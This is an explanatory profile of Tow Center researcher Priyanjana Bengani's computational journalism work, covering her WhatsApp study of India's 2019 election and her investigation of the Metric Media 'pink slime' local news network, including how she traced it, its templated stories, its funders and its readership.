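# Priyanjana Bengani: computational journalism research at Columbia's Tow Center

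## Training, posts and the study of WhatsApp in India's 2019 election

Priyanjana Bengani is a researcher at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, part of Columbia University's journalism school in New York, which studies how technology is changing the news. She works in computational journalism, which uses programming and data analysis to find or test stories. Since 2019 she has tracked a large network of pink slime sites, which look like independent local news but mainly publish partisan or promotional content while hiding their purpose, owners or funders. She has also written with Jonathan Stray and Luke Thorburn about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which items to show a user.

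Bengani earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and business studies at the University of Warwick and completed Columbia's dual master's degree in computer science and journalism in 2017, according to the Tow Center's *Pri Bengani* page. Students on the dual degree take a computational journalism seminar that covers recommendation systems, statistics, visualisation and the use of network analysis in investigations, according to Columbia Journalism School's *Journalism and Computer Science*. Bengani later worked on both recommendation and network analysis.

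Her articles in the Columbia Journalism Review begin in November 2018. In October 2020 the magazine listed her as a senior research fellow at the Tow Center. She is now the center's Tow Computational Journalism Fellow, and was listed under that title in May 2026 on the programme of Dataharvest (2026), a European conference for investigative journalists. Her session for beginners covered how to find out who is behind a website. Generative AI has made this harder because one operator can now run hundreds of sites with little effort. At Columbia she co-teaches a course on Information Warfare Reporting, and she earlier co-taught a class on algorithms for the Lede Program, the journalism school's intensive training in data and code.

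### Three shorter projects

Ten days after the mass shooting at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh on 27 October 2018, the Columbia Journalism Review published Bengani's analysis of which news outlets had linked to which in their coverage. It covered about 500 stories that forty national and Pennsylvania news organisations had posted on Twitter over three days, and mapped the links as a network, with outlets as points and citations as arrows. National outlets mostly linked to local ones for on-the-ground reporting, such as the suspect's background or neighbours' reactions. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, one of the two local papers that drew the most links, linked to national outlets only in one round-up of essays and editorials. The article acknowledged that links miss much of the borrowing between outlets. The Associated Press barely appears on the map, because the many outlets that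 reprinted its first reports or shared bylines with it seldom linked to its website.

Two years later Bengani and Ian Karbal, a fellow at the *Columbia Journalism Review*, tested Facebook's promise that its software found and labelled copies of posts that outside fact-checkers had rated. For the magazine's *Five Days of Facebook Fact-Checking*, published on 30 October 2020, they took the seventy-odd claims that Facebook's ten US partners had debunked between 1 and 5 October, the days between President Trump's COVID-19 diagnosis and his release from hospital. They searched Facebook and Instagram for each claim by keyword, partly through CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that indexed public pages and groups, and checked every match by hand for a label. They found more than 1,100 matching posts, fewer than half of which were labelled.

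Many of the posts that Facebook missed were small variations on ones it had already labelled. Of 23 copies of one meme, only two had a fact-check, and the main visible differences were a white border and a source credit. Changing "WY" to "Wyoming" in a meme that listed supposedly mask-free states was enough to avoid the label. Facebook had also said it would link posts about voting to its voting information hub, but only 12 of 105 posts with debunked claims about postal ballots and election fraud had the link. A Facebook spokesperson said the company used technology to find near-identical versions, but did not explain the examples that the Tow Center had sent.

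The overall share of posts with labels needs careful interpretation because the 1,100 posts were not a random sample from Facebook. Bengani and Karbal collected them by hand, aiming for at least twenty examples of each claim and widening their search whenever they met a new variant. A stricter definition of "similar" would probably have raised the share with labels. They could also see only public posts, which accounted for 42,000 of the more than 700,000 Facebook interactions with one story about forced vaccination. The paired cases seem to us better evidence, since an image labelled in one place but not in another shows a failure of matching however the researchers found it.

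After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Bengani compiled a running record of how platforms, publishers and governments were changing what people in the two countries could read and watch. *A Platform and Publishers Timeline of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), published by the Columbia Journalism Review on 9 March with a public dataset, covered government requests to platforms, sanctions and new laws, platform policy changes, and substitute technology for services that had gone down. *In the Ukraine invasion, freedom of press also suffers* (2022), from the Greek journalism organisation iMEdD, credited her with also documenting which parts of the world each restriction affected. The timeline logs these actions but does not measure their effects.

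### Getting into closed groups

All three projects used material that an outsider could look up. WhatsApp, which Facebook also owns, offers very little such material. It encrypts messages end to end, so only the phones in a conversation can decrypt them, and in 2019 it gave researchers no application programming interface (API) through which their software could request data. Members of a group can see one another's phone numbers but cannot check who is using them, and anyone could name a group "The Official BJP Group".

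India's general election, with voting from 11 April to 19 May 2019, made this gap pressing. More than 400 million of the 460 million Indians online used WhatsApp, many of them in group chats of up to 256 people. The main contest was between Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and the Indian National Congress, led by Rahul Gandhi. The Hindustan Times had reported that the BJP planned three WhatsApp groups for each of the country's 927,533 polling stations. Bengani's *India had its first 'WhatsApp election'* (2019), published in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how a Tow Center team tried to observe some of this traffic. Ishaan Jhaveri, a research fellow at the center, contributed to the project.

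An administrator can add people to a WhatsApp group, or people can join through an invite link. The team relied on links. It first crawled the open web for them, as researchers in Brazil had done. Some websites exist only to list such links. The team then collected more from Twitter, Facebook and groups it had already joined. It picked groups with plainly political names, such as "Mission 2019" and "Youth Congress", and concentrated on those with messages in Hindi or English, the languages its lead researcher could read.

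The team began with one iPhone and a new US number. Within days about fifty groups had removed the number, and WhatsApp then banned it when it was in around 600 groups. The team never learned whether the ban came because it had joined too many groups or because too many administrators had reported a foreign number. It started again with six phones and kept each below 300 groups. WhatsApp banned it twice more, once when a phone had joined only twenty groups, possibly because the team had tried to automate joining through WhatsApp's desktop program and so looked like a bot.

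In all the team joined about 1,400 groups between 1 March and 17 May. Administrators threw it out of about 200, and it left another 240 that turned out to be marketing spam, pornography or job boards, which put it in just under a thousand groups by the time of the election. Collection ran until 16 June, four weeks after voting ended. When a phone filled up, the researchers backed it up, cleared its chats, and used a commercial program to pull the message database and the media files out of the backup. The result was more than a terabyte of data and 1.09 million messages, which they sorted by type:

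| Type of message | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Text only | 500,000 |
| Images | 300,000 |
| Links | 144,000 |
| Videos | 118,000 |
| Audio files | 12,000 |
| PDFs | 4,000 |
| Contact cards | 500 |

### What the messages held

Images, videos and links made up 52 percent of the messages, and plain text 45 percent. Anyone monitoring political talk on WhatsApp with a keyword search over text would therefore miss about half of what people sent.

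Message traffic followed the news more than the campaign calendar. The busiest day was 23 May, when the results came out. Traffic also rose after 17 March, when Modi added "Chowkidar" (watchman) to his Twitter name to reclaim the word from an opposition slogan that called the watchman a thief, and again ten days later, when India shot down a satellite with a missile. Messages fell almost to nothing during the festival of Holi and on 14 April, a day of regional holidays. The daily totals are not fully comparable because the team was still joining groups through March and April, so a quiet day early on may partly reflect the smaller number of groups.

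WhatsApp had marked 35% of the media items as forwarded. The true share of second-hand material must be higher, because the mark does not appear when someone copies and pastes. By then, WhatsApp let users forward a message to no more than five people or groups at once. In a handful of cases the team saw people get around this limit, presumably by pressing the forward button several times. The team had no data from before the limit, so it could not tell whether the limit had reduced forwarding.

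The team also traced the ten media items that appeared most widely. None of them was among the most-forwarded items, which suggests that a forwarding count alone is a poor guide to what is circulating. The most widely shared was a video of a woman desecrating the Indian flag in front of a Pakistani one. It appeared 268 times in 167 groups within a week and then faded. A video that purported to show police brutality was shared 141 times in 111 groups, mostly in the second week of May. The authorities told news organisations that the footage was two years old. A video of violence at a BJP motorcycle rally in Calcutta circulated for longer, appearing about 150 times over the course of the election period and almost never afterwards. Bengani thought people were probably sharing it to get out the vote.

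Of the other items on the list, both audio files favoured the BJP or attacked Congress, and two of the images were portraits of Modi. The second most-shared item overall, which 138 accounts posted 219 times, was an advertisement for a mobile gaming platform featuring the captain of the Indian cricket team.

More than half of the 144,000 links led to other social networks, most often YouTube. Links to news organisations were rare in these groups. The Hindi service of the broadcaster NDTV received just over 700, and no other national outlet had more than 300. The magazine corrected the article after an earlier version misstated the news figures. The count would not include journalism shared as screenshots or clips.

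The study was meant to assess manipulation as well as general political talk, but it made less progress on manipulation. The article doesn't estimate how many messages were false or how many came from organised party workers. Its evidence on deception consists of individual cases, such as the old police video.

### Privacy, and the groups an outsider cannot join

Entering private chats to study them raises an ethical problem. According to *Considerations for Closed Messaging Research in Democratic Contexts* (2020), a draft from the Carter Center, a US organisation that observes elections, these chats host conversations of public importance and many people can join them, but encryption and the private nature of the messages make the ethics of collecting them unclear. Six months later, Prabhakar, Sehat and Kaminski (2021) still treated the question as open in *Ethical Approaches to Closed Messaging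 Research*.

The Tow Center team had to set its own rules for studying WhatsApp groups in 2019. It joined only groups with at least sixty participants, because it considered groups of that size less private than smaller ones. The researchers put smaller groups with clearly political names on a waiting list, checked it almost daily, and joined any that reached sixty. They used the name "Tow Center" on the app, identified themselves in their profile as a research group at Columbia, and never posted. When an administrator removed them, they did not rejoin under another name.

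The team lost data by following these rules, which is some evidence that it took them seriously. The rules still fall well short of consent, because a member of a 200-person group might never notice a silent participant, let alone read its profile. The threshold of sixty is also a judgement that isn't based on any particular theory. Bengani left the fuller discussion of ethics to later instalments of the series.

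The same choices limit how far the findings apply. To enter the data, a group had to publish its invite link, have a recognisably political name, reach sixty members and let a US phone number stay. Families, friends and colleagues do not post invite links to their chats on the web, and a party's more guarded groups may add members only by hand. Members often pointed out foreign numbers and asked administrators to remove them, so the data probably also lacks the wariest of the open groups. The remaining groups are closer to the parties' public outreach than to ordinary political conversation, and they probably contain more campaign material and more committed supporters than WhatsApp as a whole.

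The sample's size does not make it representative. Three groups for every polling station would come to about 2.8 million groups for the BJP alone, 2,000 times the 1,400 in the study. More than three quarters of the messages came from the 250 busiest groups. Bengani wrote that the analysis made no claim to represent political discourse across a country of 1.38 billion people and more than 400 languages.

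For a study of India's next general election, in 2024, Princeton University's Digital Witness Lab took nearly the opposite approach, working with the news site Rest of World on just twenty groups in Mandi, a Himalayan town of about 26,000 people. The lab described its method in *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups* (2024), published by the Pulitzer Center. Srishti Jaswal, a journalist who lives in Mandi, joined the groups through public links and through invitations from administrators, which the Tow Center could not get because it used an American number and stayed silent. The lab counted a group as public if it had at least six members and existed to broadcast to a community or discuss public events, whereas the Tow Center had relied on size. The lab also redacted phone numbers and display names, a step that Bengani's article does not mention.

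The lab used local reporting to establish who ran each group. Ten were openly BJP groups, five were "surrogates" that party workers managed without saying so, and five were ordinary community groups. When Modi inaugurated a Hindu temple in Ayodhya in January 2024, average daily messages rose from 124 to 234 in the party groups and from 129 to 255 in the surrogates, but only from 62 to 72 in the community groups. Researchers also labelled the content of 713 forwarded messages by hand. The groups are a convenience sample from one town over four weeks, and none belong to any other party. Tech Policy Press' *Dispatches on Tech and Democracy* (2024) cited Rest of World's figure of at least 5 million BJP-run groups nationwide.

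## How Bengani found the Metric Media sites

In October 2019 Carol Thompson, a reporter at the Lansing State Journal in Michigan, wrote about unfamiliar websites with names like the Lansing Sun and the Ann Arbor Times. There were nearly forty, and Matt Grossmann, a researcher at Michigan State University, had noticed them first, according to WKAR's *A Rash Of News Sites Impersonate Local Papers Across Michigan* (2019). The sites presented themselves as unbiased local news, though Grossmann thought many of the Lansing Sun's articles leaned right. All belonged to a new company, Metric Media. An "About" page that Deadline Detroit quoted described the site as "one of hundreds and eventually thousands" that the company was launching.

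In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Investigating local partisan shadow news* (2020), Bengani said she could publish her investigation only because of Thompson's article. She had read the company's plan for a thousand sites and wondered how many already existed. Reporters at the Michigan Daily, the Guardian and the New York Times soon found more, bringing the known total to about 200. Some of them traced the sites to an older company, Journatic.

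### Journatic and the origin of the label

Brian Timpone, a conservative businessman and former journalist, founded Journatic in Chicago in 2006. The company used software and low-paid freelancers, some of them in the Philippines, to turn public records such as property sales and school test scores into short local items. In April 2012 the publisher of the Chicago Tribune invested in Journatic and hired it to produce TribLocal, a group of 90 town websites and 22 weekly print editions.

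The Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *Pink Slime* recounts how the arrangement soon collapsed. Ryan Zickgraf, who had worked for Journatic, described its methods on the radio programme This American Life, which also revealed that articles produced in the Philippines carried invented bylines. Zickgraf compared the product to "pink slime", a whistleblower's name for the processed meat scraps added to hamburgers. The Houston Chronicle then found at least 350 false bylines in articles Journatic had supplied, and the Tribune suspended its partnership over a plagiarised story. Journatic renamed itself Locality Labs in 2013 and later Pipeline Media.

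In 2012 people complained about cheap, outsourced work that appeared in established newspapers under false names, and few worried about politics. The Tow Center now uses the label for sites that hide a partisan or promotional purpose. It considers automation common among these sites but not required.

### Linking one site to another

Bengani published her method with her first report on the network, *Hundreds of 'pink slime' local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019). She began with one site from Thompson's article and saw that many of its stories came from the Michigan Business Daily. There was a similar "business daily" for every state and for Washington, DC. She looked up Rhode Island's in RiskIQ, a cybersecurity service that records the tracking codes in websites' source code. Site owners install these codes to get statistics about their visitors. RiskIQ listed 138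 sites with the same code from one provider, New Relic.

One of the 138 was Blockshopper, a property-news site from Timpone's time at Journatic. WHOIS domain registration records showed that Timpone had also registered others on the list, including the Chicago City Wire. Bengani then entered all 138 domains into two databases that record the IP address, or server location, of each website. Each address led to more sites on the same server. She ran those sites through RiskIQ, found more shared codes and therefore more sites, and repeated the process. She checked the matches by hand to remove false ones, and searched company, nonprofit and campaign finance records for the people involved.

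These signals are not equally good evidence that the same people control two sites:

| Signal | Strength | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same analytics code | Strong, because rivals would not want to pool their visitor data | The sites may share a contractor and have different owners |
| Same server | Weak alone, stronger alongside other matches | Hosting companies put unrelated customers on one address |
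| Same name in WHOIS records | Strong where the name is visible | Many owners hide their details |
| Privacy policy naming the same company | Strong, as the operator's own statement | Pages can be blank or contradict one another |
| Same page template or reporters' names | Suggestive | Separate publishers can buy the same design or articles |
| Same officers in company records | Strong for control of the companies | The records may not list the companies' websites |

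Unrelated websites can share a server. Bengani showed this by looking up one site hosted by Squarespace and one by Wix, two popular website builders. Each site's IP address also served more than five million other domains. But the 450 sites in the network she was studying used only about 25 addresses, with some odd groupings. Metric Media's Maryland sites shared a server with the Illinois sites of Local Government Information Services (LGIS), supposedly a separate publisher. Another server hosted Tobacco Newswire, the publisher Franklin Archer's corporate website, and the website of Liberty Principles, a political action committee (PAC), which raises and spends money on elections. Dan Proft, a conservative activist and radio host in Illinois, ran the PAC.

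No single piece of evidence linked all the sites. Most Metric Media sites lacked the New Relic code that had started the search, although the Maryland ones had it. A Quantcast code linked Metric Media with LGIS and the Record, a chain of legal newspapers, but Franklin Archer's sites did not use it. The case for treating all of them as one network therefore depends on overlapping links. Sites in several of the groups also named Locality Labs in their privacy policies, which supports the case.

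Timpone told the Tow Center that Locality Labs used its technology to turn public records into news for large newspaper companies and for start-ups such as LGIS. If so, some of the shared codes might show only that two publishers had hired the same supplier. A later case partly supports this. *'Pink slime' network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* (2022) describes a group of websites that attacked the governor of Illinois and shared codes and servers with the news network. They belonged to another of Proft's PACs, which had paid Pipeline Media for a "website". The shared codes and servers did reflect a business relationship, but the PAC and the news publishers were separate organisations.

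Company records are better evidence of control, and that evidence grew stronger over time. In 2019 Bengani wrote that it was unclear whether Timpone had any link to Bradley Cameron, the management consultant behind Metric Media. By 2022 public records listed both men as executives of Pipeline Media.

### From 450 sites to 1,250

The December 2019 report counted at least 450 sites, more than twice as many as earlier reporting had found. They belonged to 21 networks under five companies. Metric Media had the most, with 189 sites in ten states, all set up within the previous year. Franklin Archer, whose chief executive was Timpone's brother, had 179. The oldest site in the data, one of the Record's legal newspapers, dated from 2004, so Metric Media had joined a fifteen-year-old operation.

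Bengani repeated the search the following summer. *As election looms, a network of mysterious 'pink slime' local news outlets* (2020), published that August, put the total at over 1,200, and she later gave it as about 1,250. Metric Media now had more than 960 of the sites and covered every state except Illinois, where LGIS already operated. California had 74 sites, and even Rhode Island had four.

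Domain records suggested that Metric Media had planned its growth before the pandemic and the closing stages of the election campaign, although the growth looked like a response to one or the other. The company had registered the domains for its new states in the second half of 2019, and nearly all of those states had live sites by the end of January 2020. Part of the apparent tripling in eight months was therefore already under way when Bengani published her first count.

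Most of the new names combined a compass point, a place and a newspaper word, as in SW Oklahoma News or NE Ohio Times. Some pink slime sites had names that showed a lack of local knowledge. Kennedy (2023), in *Priyanjana Bengani talks about 'pink slime' news sites*, pointed out that the North Boston News was named after a place that does not exist.

### Stories from a template

For two weeks from 26 November 2019, Bengani collected everything the sites published through their RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of new articles. She found more than 15,000 unique stories, or over 50,000 counting duplicates. Only about a hundred, less than 1 percent, carried a human reporter's byline. The 2019 report gives this count for the 189 Metric Media sites, but the Tow Center's later compilation gives it for all 450.

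The remaining 99 percent included press releases as well as stories written by software. The August 2020 report used a broader category and found that over 90 percent of stories were either generated from public data or reworked from other publishers. Even some stories with a named author were write-ups of public data, such as a ranking of state wine taxes, rather than original reporting.

A template story starts with a table of public data, such as one with a row for every county. Someone writes two or three stories from different rows, keeps the words they share, and replaces the rest with blanks for the place, the figure and the comparison. Software then fills the blanks from every row and posts each story to the matching local site. Much federal data is broken down by state, so one template can produce nearly the same article for all fifty states. Bengani found a single story on more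 than 850 domains, with different stock photographs.

The stories can be very dull. Atlanta Civic Circle's *Is there pink slime in your local news* (2024) found that the top headline on NW Atlanta News was about the median age in Bartow County, Georgia, which was 38, a year below the national figure. Three more stories were about the cheapest petrol in three counties.

None of this required generative AI, which has since made such sites easier to run. It may also make copies harder to spot, because a language model can word each version differently, whereas a template repeats the same sentences on every site.

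Templates can also be used to make a political argument. Before the 2020 election, a nonprofit funded by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave $350 million to local election offices. Conservative groups said the money had helped Joe Biden, although an independent audit found that it had not skewed the results. The network published more than 650 stories about the grants on 380 of its sites, according to *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million on the Metric Media* (2024). One template used the word "rises" even where Biden's support had fallen, so the Hilton Head Reporter's headline about Jasper County, South Carolina, was "After Zuckerberg donations, Democrat support in Jasper rises -3% in 2020 election".

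The template apparently had "rises" as a fixed word and the percentage as a blank, so a fall came out as a negative rise. The article's first line had the same problem, reporting that Democratic turnout had grown by 20.6 percent and Republican turnout by "only 36.5%". Whoever wrote the template had chosen the conclusion before the software filled in the county's results. The Tow Center found 47 headlines that mentioned both electoral interference and the change in the Democratic vote for places where Republican turnout had gone up.

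Bengani thinks the duller stories also have a use. In the 2020 interview, she cited research suggesting that people are more inclined to trust news backed by data, and argued that a site full of headlines with numbers makes its other stories seem more legitimate. *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, a later computational study of the network, cites her for the related point that readers struggle to tell the mixture from real community news. The argument is plausible, but her counts can't test it because they show only that the two kinds of story appeared side by side, not how readers reacted.

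The line between harmless filler and partisan material is also less clear than the argument implies. About 9,000 of the network's templated stories tracked teachers who had signed an online pledge to keep teaching critical race theory, an academic approach to racism in law and institutions that many conservatives want out of schools. One headline reported that no new teachers in West New York had signed that week.

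### Community Newsmaker

Local importance did not guide the sites' choice of subjects, and they often ignored events that a local paper would put on its front page. When a building collapsed in Miami in June 2021, the network's forty or so Florida sites produced one story between them, six days later. None of its roughly fifteen Louisiana sites mentioned Hurricane Ida. Yet Bengani had seen the network become very active during the 2020 protests in Kenosha, Wisconsin, after police shot Jacob Blake, a Black man.

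In *Advocacy groups and Metric Media collaborate on local 'community news'* (2021), Bengani, with contributions from the research assistant Joyce Guo, looked for an explanation in a service called Community Newsmaker. Metric Media had launched it in 2020 so that ordinary people could pitch stories to its writers through an online form. Some advocacy groups had their own pages on the service, but its homepage did not mention them. One page belonged to Convention of States, a campaign for constitutional amendments to limit federal power. Its parent organisation, Citizens for Self-Governance, was a client of Cameron's consultancy. CatholicVote, a conservative advocacy group, had a page where supporters could book half-hour interviews with writers on topics such as abortion and school choice.

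Bengani found the hidden pages by searching a database of internet addresses for everything ending in the service's domain name. She checked the results against the security certificates issued for that domain and found the same fourteen pages. She then searched the network's articles for the groups, their leaders and their arguments. Finally, she searched Facebook's public library of political adverts from the five weeks before the 2020 election for each of the 1,200 sites, and examined a year of adverts from CatholicVote and Convention of States.

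The overlap with Convention of States was mostly in the articles. More than a hundred stories on sixty sites promoted its campaign against pandemic lockdowns, and none disclosed that the group was working with Metric Media. Over a dozen others presented the views of Convention of States members or leaders as those of individual voters, usually without mentioning their affiliation.

CatholicVote ran 424 adverts on Facebook in 2020, and 47 of them linked to Metric Media stories. All 47 ran in the last twelve days before the election. CatholicVote advertised only one other outside publisher that year. Facebook pages for the Catholic Tribune, a group of seven sites in the network, ran adverts inviting people to answer survey questions, such as whether they would support another lockdown. The sites turned the answers into more than twenty articles about what Catholics in various states believed,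 and CatholicVote then paid to promote some of these articles.

Stories about the hotel industry showed the clearest sign of scripted material. Over a hundred near-identical stories featured employees of Ashford or its related firms. Ashford, a hotel investment company, was another of Cameron's clients. Many stories contained complaints about lenders during the pandemic, and some attributed identical quotations to different people. Ashford's chief executive, Monty Bennett, told the Tow Center that most of its findings were wrong but gave no specifics. Cameron, Timpone and the two advocacy groups did not respond.

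A Convention of States document from March 2020 openly described Community Newsmaker as a collaboration between its parent organisation and Metric Media's foundation, but Bengani could not establish whether the pitch form had ever led to a published article. The same material could have reached the writers through press releases or Cameron's consultancy.

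## Who paid for the network, and how much it matters

Servers and company records helped Bengani work out who ran the sites, but not who paid for them. Bradley Cameron said "private investors" had retained him to build a national media business, but did not name them. She therefore looked for the money in the accounts of organisations that have to report their spending.

PACs report to federal or state regulators whom they paid, how much and for what, and the public can see these reports almost immediately. Nonprofits name their grant recipients and some of their contractors on Form 990, a yearly tax return that usually becomes public one to two years later. Someone who received a partisan newspaper in October 2022 could in principle have found a PAC's payment to its publisher before voting, but a nonprofit's payment for the same paper would have become public in 2023 or 2024.

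### Grants, then campaign money

Bengani published her first findings on the network's funding in *The Metric Media network runs more than 1,200 local news sites* (Columbia Journalism Review, October 2021). The latest tax returns she could get were for 2019. That year the Metric Media Foundation, the network's nonprofit arm, reported revenue of $407,500, and she traced $260,000 of it to three other nonprofits. The largest grant, $172,500, came from DonorsTrust, which passes money on to mostly conservative causes and does not have to name its donors. DonorsTrust gave the foundation another $1.27 million in 2020, but Bengani could not add that figure to her article until January 2022, fourteen months after the presidential election.

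More than half of the foundation's 2019 revenue went to Franklin Archer, one of the network's companies, for "publishing". American Independent Media, which had given the foundation $70,000, also paid Franklin Archer and LGIS, the Illinois publisher, $316,000 directly. John Tillman, a conservative activist, was president of American Independent Media and secretary of LGIS. He had told the Michigan Campaign Finance Network that his organisations had separate boards and operated independently.

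These grants do not show that a donor paid for any particular story. DonorsTrust marked its money "for general operations", and Bengani wrote that tax filings alone could not show how a $17,500 grant from a Christian charity had affected coverage.

PAC reports connected the money to elections more directly. A week before the 2022 midterms, Bengani reported in the Columbia Journalism Review that three PACs had paid the network at least $1.6 million. Restoration PAC paid $1.37 million and People Who Play by the Rules paid $226,668. Richard Uihlein, who founded a shipping-supplies company, largely funded both. The remaining $57,075 came from Defend Texas Liberty, whose main funder was the oil executive Tim Dunn. State records listed Dunn as a manager of Pipeline Media.

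Cameron's lawyers replied that Pipeline Advisors, another of the companies, had never received PAC money and had no relation to Pipeline Media. But two of the PACs had reported paying Pipeline Advisors, and one of them had paid both companies. The lawyers did not answer when the Tow Center asked them to explain.

### What the $14 million includes

In August 2024, with the tax returns for 2021 and 2022 available, Bengani put the total for those two years at over $14 million. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million* (2024) bases this on about 25 payments to seven entities, from four PACs and four nonprofits:

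| Payer | Main backer | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration of America (nonprofit) | Uihlein | $4.6 million | Research and consulting |
| Restoration PAC | Uihlein | $1.78 million | Production costs, consulting |
| People Who Play by the Rules PAC | Uihlein | $1.18 million | Website, text messages, consulting |
| Saving Arizona PAC | Peter Thiel, a technology investor | $240,000 | Consulting, printing and postage |
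| Defend Texas Liberty PAC | Dunn | $57,075 | Advertising |
| Metric Media Foundation (nonprofit) | Mostly unidentified | $4.8 million | Publishing and distribution |
| Franklin News Foundation and Institute for Citizen-Focused Service (nonprofits) | Various | $1.3 million | Marketing, public relations, content |

The Uihlein-backed groups account for about $7.5 million and the three other nonprofits for about $6 million. Because of rounding, the rows add up to slightly less than $14 million.

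A third of the $14 million total is money that the network's own foundation paid to its sister companies. Without those payments, the total is about $9.2 million. In 2022, for example, the foundation took in $3.6 million and passed $3.4 million of it to Pipeline Advisors and Pipeline Media. The foundation's income had to come from somewhere, so $14 million may be a fair estimate of what the companies received. But Bengani did not establish who supplied that income, and DonorsTrust had made no grants to the foundation since 2020, so $9.2 million is the better measure of what identified outside groups spent.

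Even some of the outside groups were close to the network. Tillman chaired the Franklin News Foundation, and Dunn funded a PAC that paid a company related to the one he helped manage. Brian Timpone's published biography says he co-founded the Voter Reference Foundation (VoteRef), a project of Restoration of America. Restoration of America's $4.6 million went to Salvo Page, which shared an address with Pipeline Media and whose formation papers Timpone had signed.

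That payment was for "research & consulting" and may have had little to do with local news. We read the $14 million as the income of a political services business that also runs news sites, rather than as the cost of running the sites.

### Services besides articles

Some of the money paid for printed newspapers. In 2022 the network mailed newspapers to people in Arizona, Kansas and Illinois. Two editions of the Grand Canyon Times promoted Blake Masters, Arizona's Republican Senate candidate, and included pages that Saving Arizona PAC had paid for. At the time, Bengani could find no payment from the PAC to the network. By 2024 she had found a payment from the PAC to Advantage Informatics, another of the network's companies, mostly for printing and postage.

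The Kansas Catholic Tribune arrived before a statewide vote on an anti-abortion amendment and carried the return address of CatholicVote, the advocacy group that had worked with the network in 2020. The Tribune's website had few articles, so Bengani concluded that the paper existed only for the referendum campaign. Most of the printed stories did appear on a sister site, the American Catholic Tribune.

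Pipeline Media also sold text messages, automated phone calls and campaign websites. People Who Play by the Rules spent $216,668 on texts and calls against Richard Irvin, a candidate in the Republican primary for governor of Illinois.

The companies did technical work as well. Local Labs, now called Pipeline Media, built the web application for VoteRef, a site that publishes states' voter rolls, including names and addresses, so that people can look for signs of fraud. The company also filed many of the public records requests that supplied the data. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, asked election officials in twelve states about VoteRef's method for spotting discrepancies, and officials in every state said the method, the data or the arithmetic was wrong. Hundreds of stories on the network's sites covered VoteRef, but Bengani found none that mentioned Timpone's role in it.

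### How many people the sites reach

The candidates named in the 2024 report all lost. Masters lost to the Democratic incumbent, and so did Darren Bailey, whom Proft's PAC backed for governor of Illinois. In Texas, Donald Huffines appeared in more than fifty favourable stories and won 12 percent of the vote in the Republican primary for governor, to incumbent Greg Abbott's more than 66 percent. A paying PAC did get the result it wanted in the primary that Bailey won, where Irvin finished third, but only 3 percent of the about $7 million it spent on that race went to Pipeline Media.

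These candidates' defeats are weak evidence for or against the network's influence, because nobody knows how they would have done without it. The Tow Center acknowledged in its compiled report that it had a "limited understanding" of who reads such sites and what effect they have.

Bengani and three Stanford researchers, Ryan Moore, Ross Dahlke and Jeffrey Hancock, measured the readership of pink slime sites for *The Consumption of Pink Slime Journalism*, using records of American adults' web browsing in the months around the 2020 election. Only 3.7 percent had visited a pink slime site, while 36.4 percent had visited a local news site and 39.1 percent a known misinformation site, according to the Local News Initiative's *As 'pink slime' aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023). The heaviest reader of pink slime sites had opened ten articles. Nobody had opened any of the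 automated stories on subjects such as petrol prices, although these made up well over half of what the sites published.

The study also found that people under thirty and Biden supporters visited the sites more often, though the numbers were small. Contrary to two common assumptions, the visitors were not mainly older conservatives, and people in places without local news were no more likely to visit. The results were from a draft that had not yet been peer reviewed.

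Browsing records cannot show who read a mailed newspaper or who saw a headline on Facebook without clicking. Penny Abernathy, who studies the decline of local news at Northwestern University, argued that the network's sites aimed to publish something divisive enough to spread on social media. In May 2022 the network's West Cook News falsely reported that a high school near Chicago was introducing race-based grading, and national conservative outlets picked up the story. Nikki Usher of the University of San Diego replied that stories from these sites spread this way as rarely as any other local story.

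Politicians can also use the articles as campaign material. Pete Brown, the Tow Center's research director, studied the Facebook page of Jim Renacci, who ran against Ohio's Republican governor in 2022. Over four months Renacci posted 82 links to the network's stories, which looked like independent coverage. These links made up more than two-thirds of the news links on his page. The Buckeye Reporter, the site he linked to most, had only six followers on its own Facebook page, but the network's stories he shared drew about 180,000 reactions, comments and shares across Facebook, 94 percent of them on his posts.

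### What readers make of them

The Tow Center also studied what ninety people in 35 states and Washington, DC, thought of the sites. Sara Rafsky wrote up the study for the compiled report. In June 2021 the researchers assigned each person one of 73 sites, usually the nearest. Participants recorded a first impression, kept a diary for five days and then gave a final assessment. They learned only at the end that the center suspected the sites of hiding their purpose.

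None of the participants had seen their assigned site before. More than a third liked it at first, often because it looked professional and had no paywall, but by the end more than two-thirds had a negative view. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Tow Center audience study* (2022), the main complaint was that nothing on the homepage changed. A majority found their site untrustworthy, yet a very narrow majority also thought its coverage was fair and balanced. About a dozen people noticed a conservative slant at the start, and roughly a third did by the end.

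The diaries give some support to Bengani's argument that dull, data-heavy stories make the rest of a site more credible. Some participants took the numbers as a sign that a site had no political agenda, and one man in California wrote that he was perhaps "bored into trusting the content". Others thought the same stories looked fake. Most participants did not check who owned their site until the researchers asked them to, and those who already trusted it did not change their minds after looking.

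The sample was not meant to represent the public, and the study's design probably led participants to judge the sites more harshly in the end than an ordinary visitor would. Someone who arrives once from a search result sees the professional layout but cannot see that the homepage is the same five days later. The sites had also sharply cut back their publishing after the 2020 election.

An experiment led by Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, suggests that algorithmically generated sites can make a favourable first impression. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert* reports that 46 percent of participants preferred such a site to a traditional one. Among those given a tip sheet on spotting credible sources, 41 percent still did.

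People can like a site without it changing how they vote. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes a field experiment that cut users' exposure to sources of repeated misinformation by about 70 percent for several months around the 2020 election. The cut had no measurable effect on many outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance. This is only indirect evidence about pink slime, because much of it is slanted or trivial but not false.

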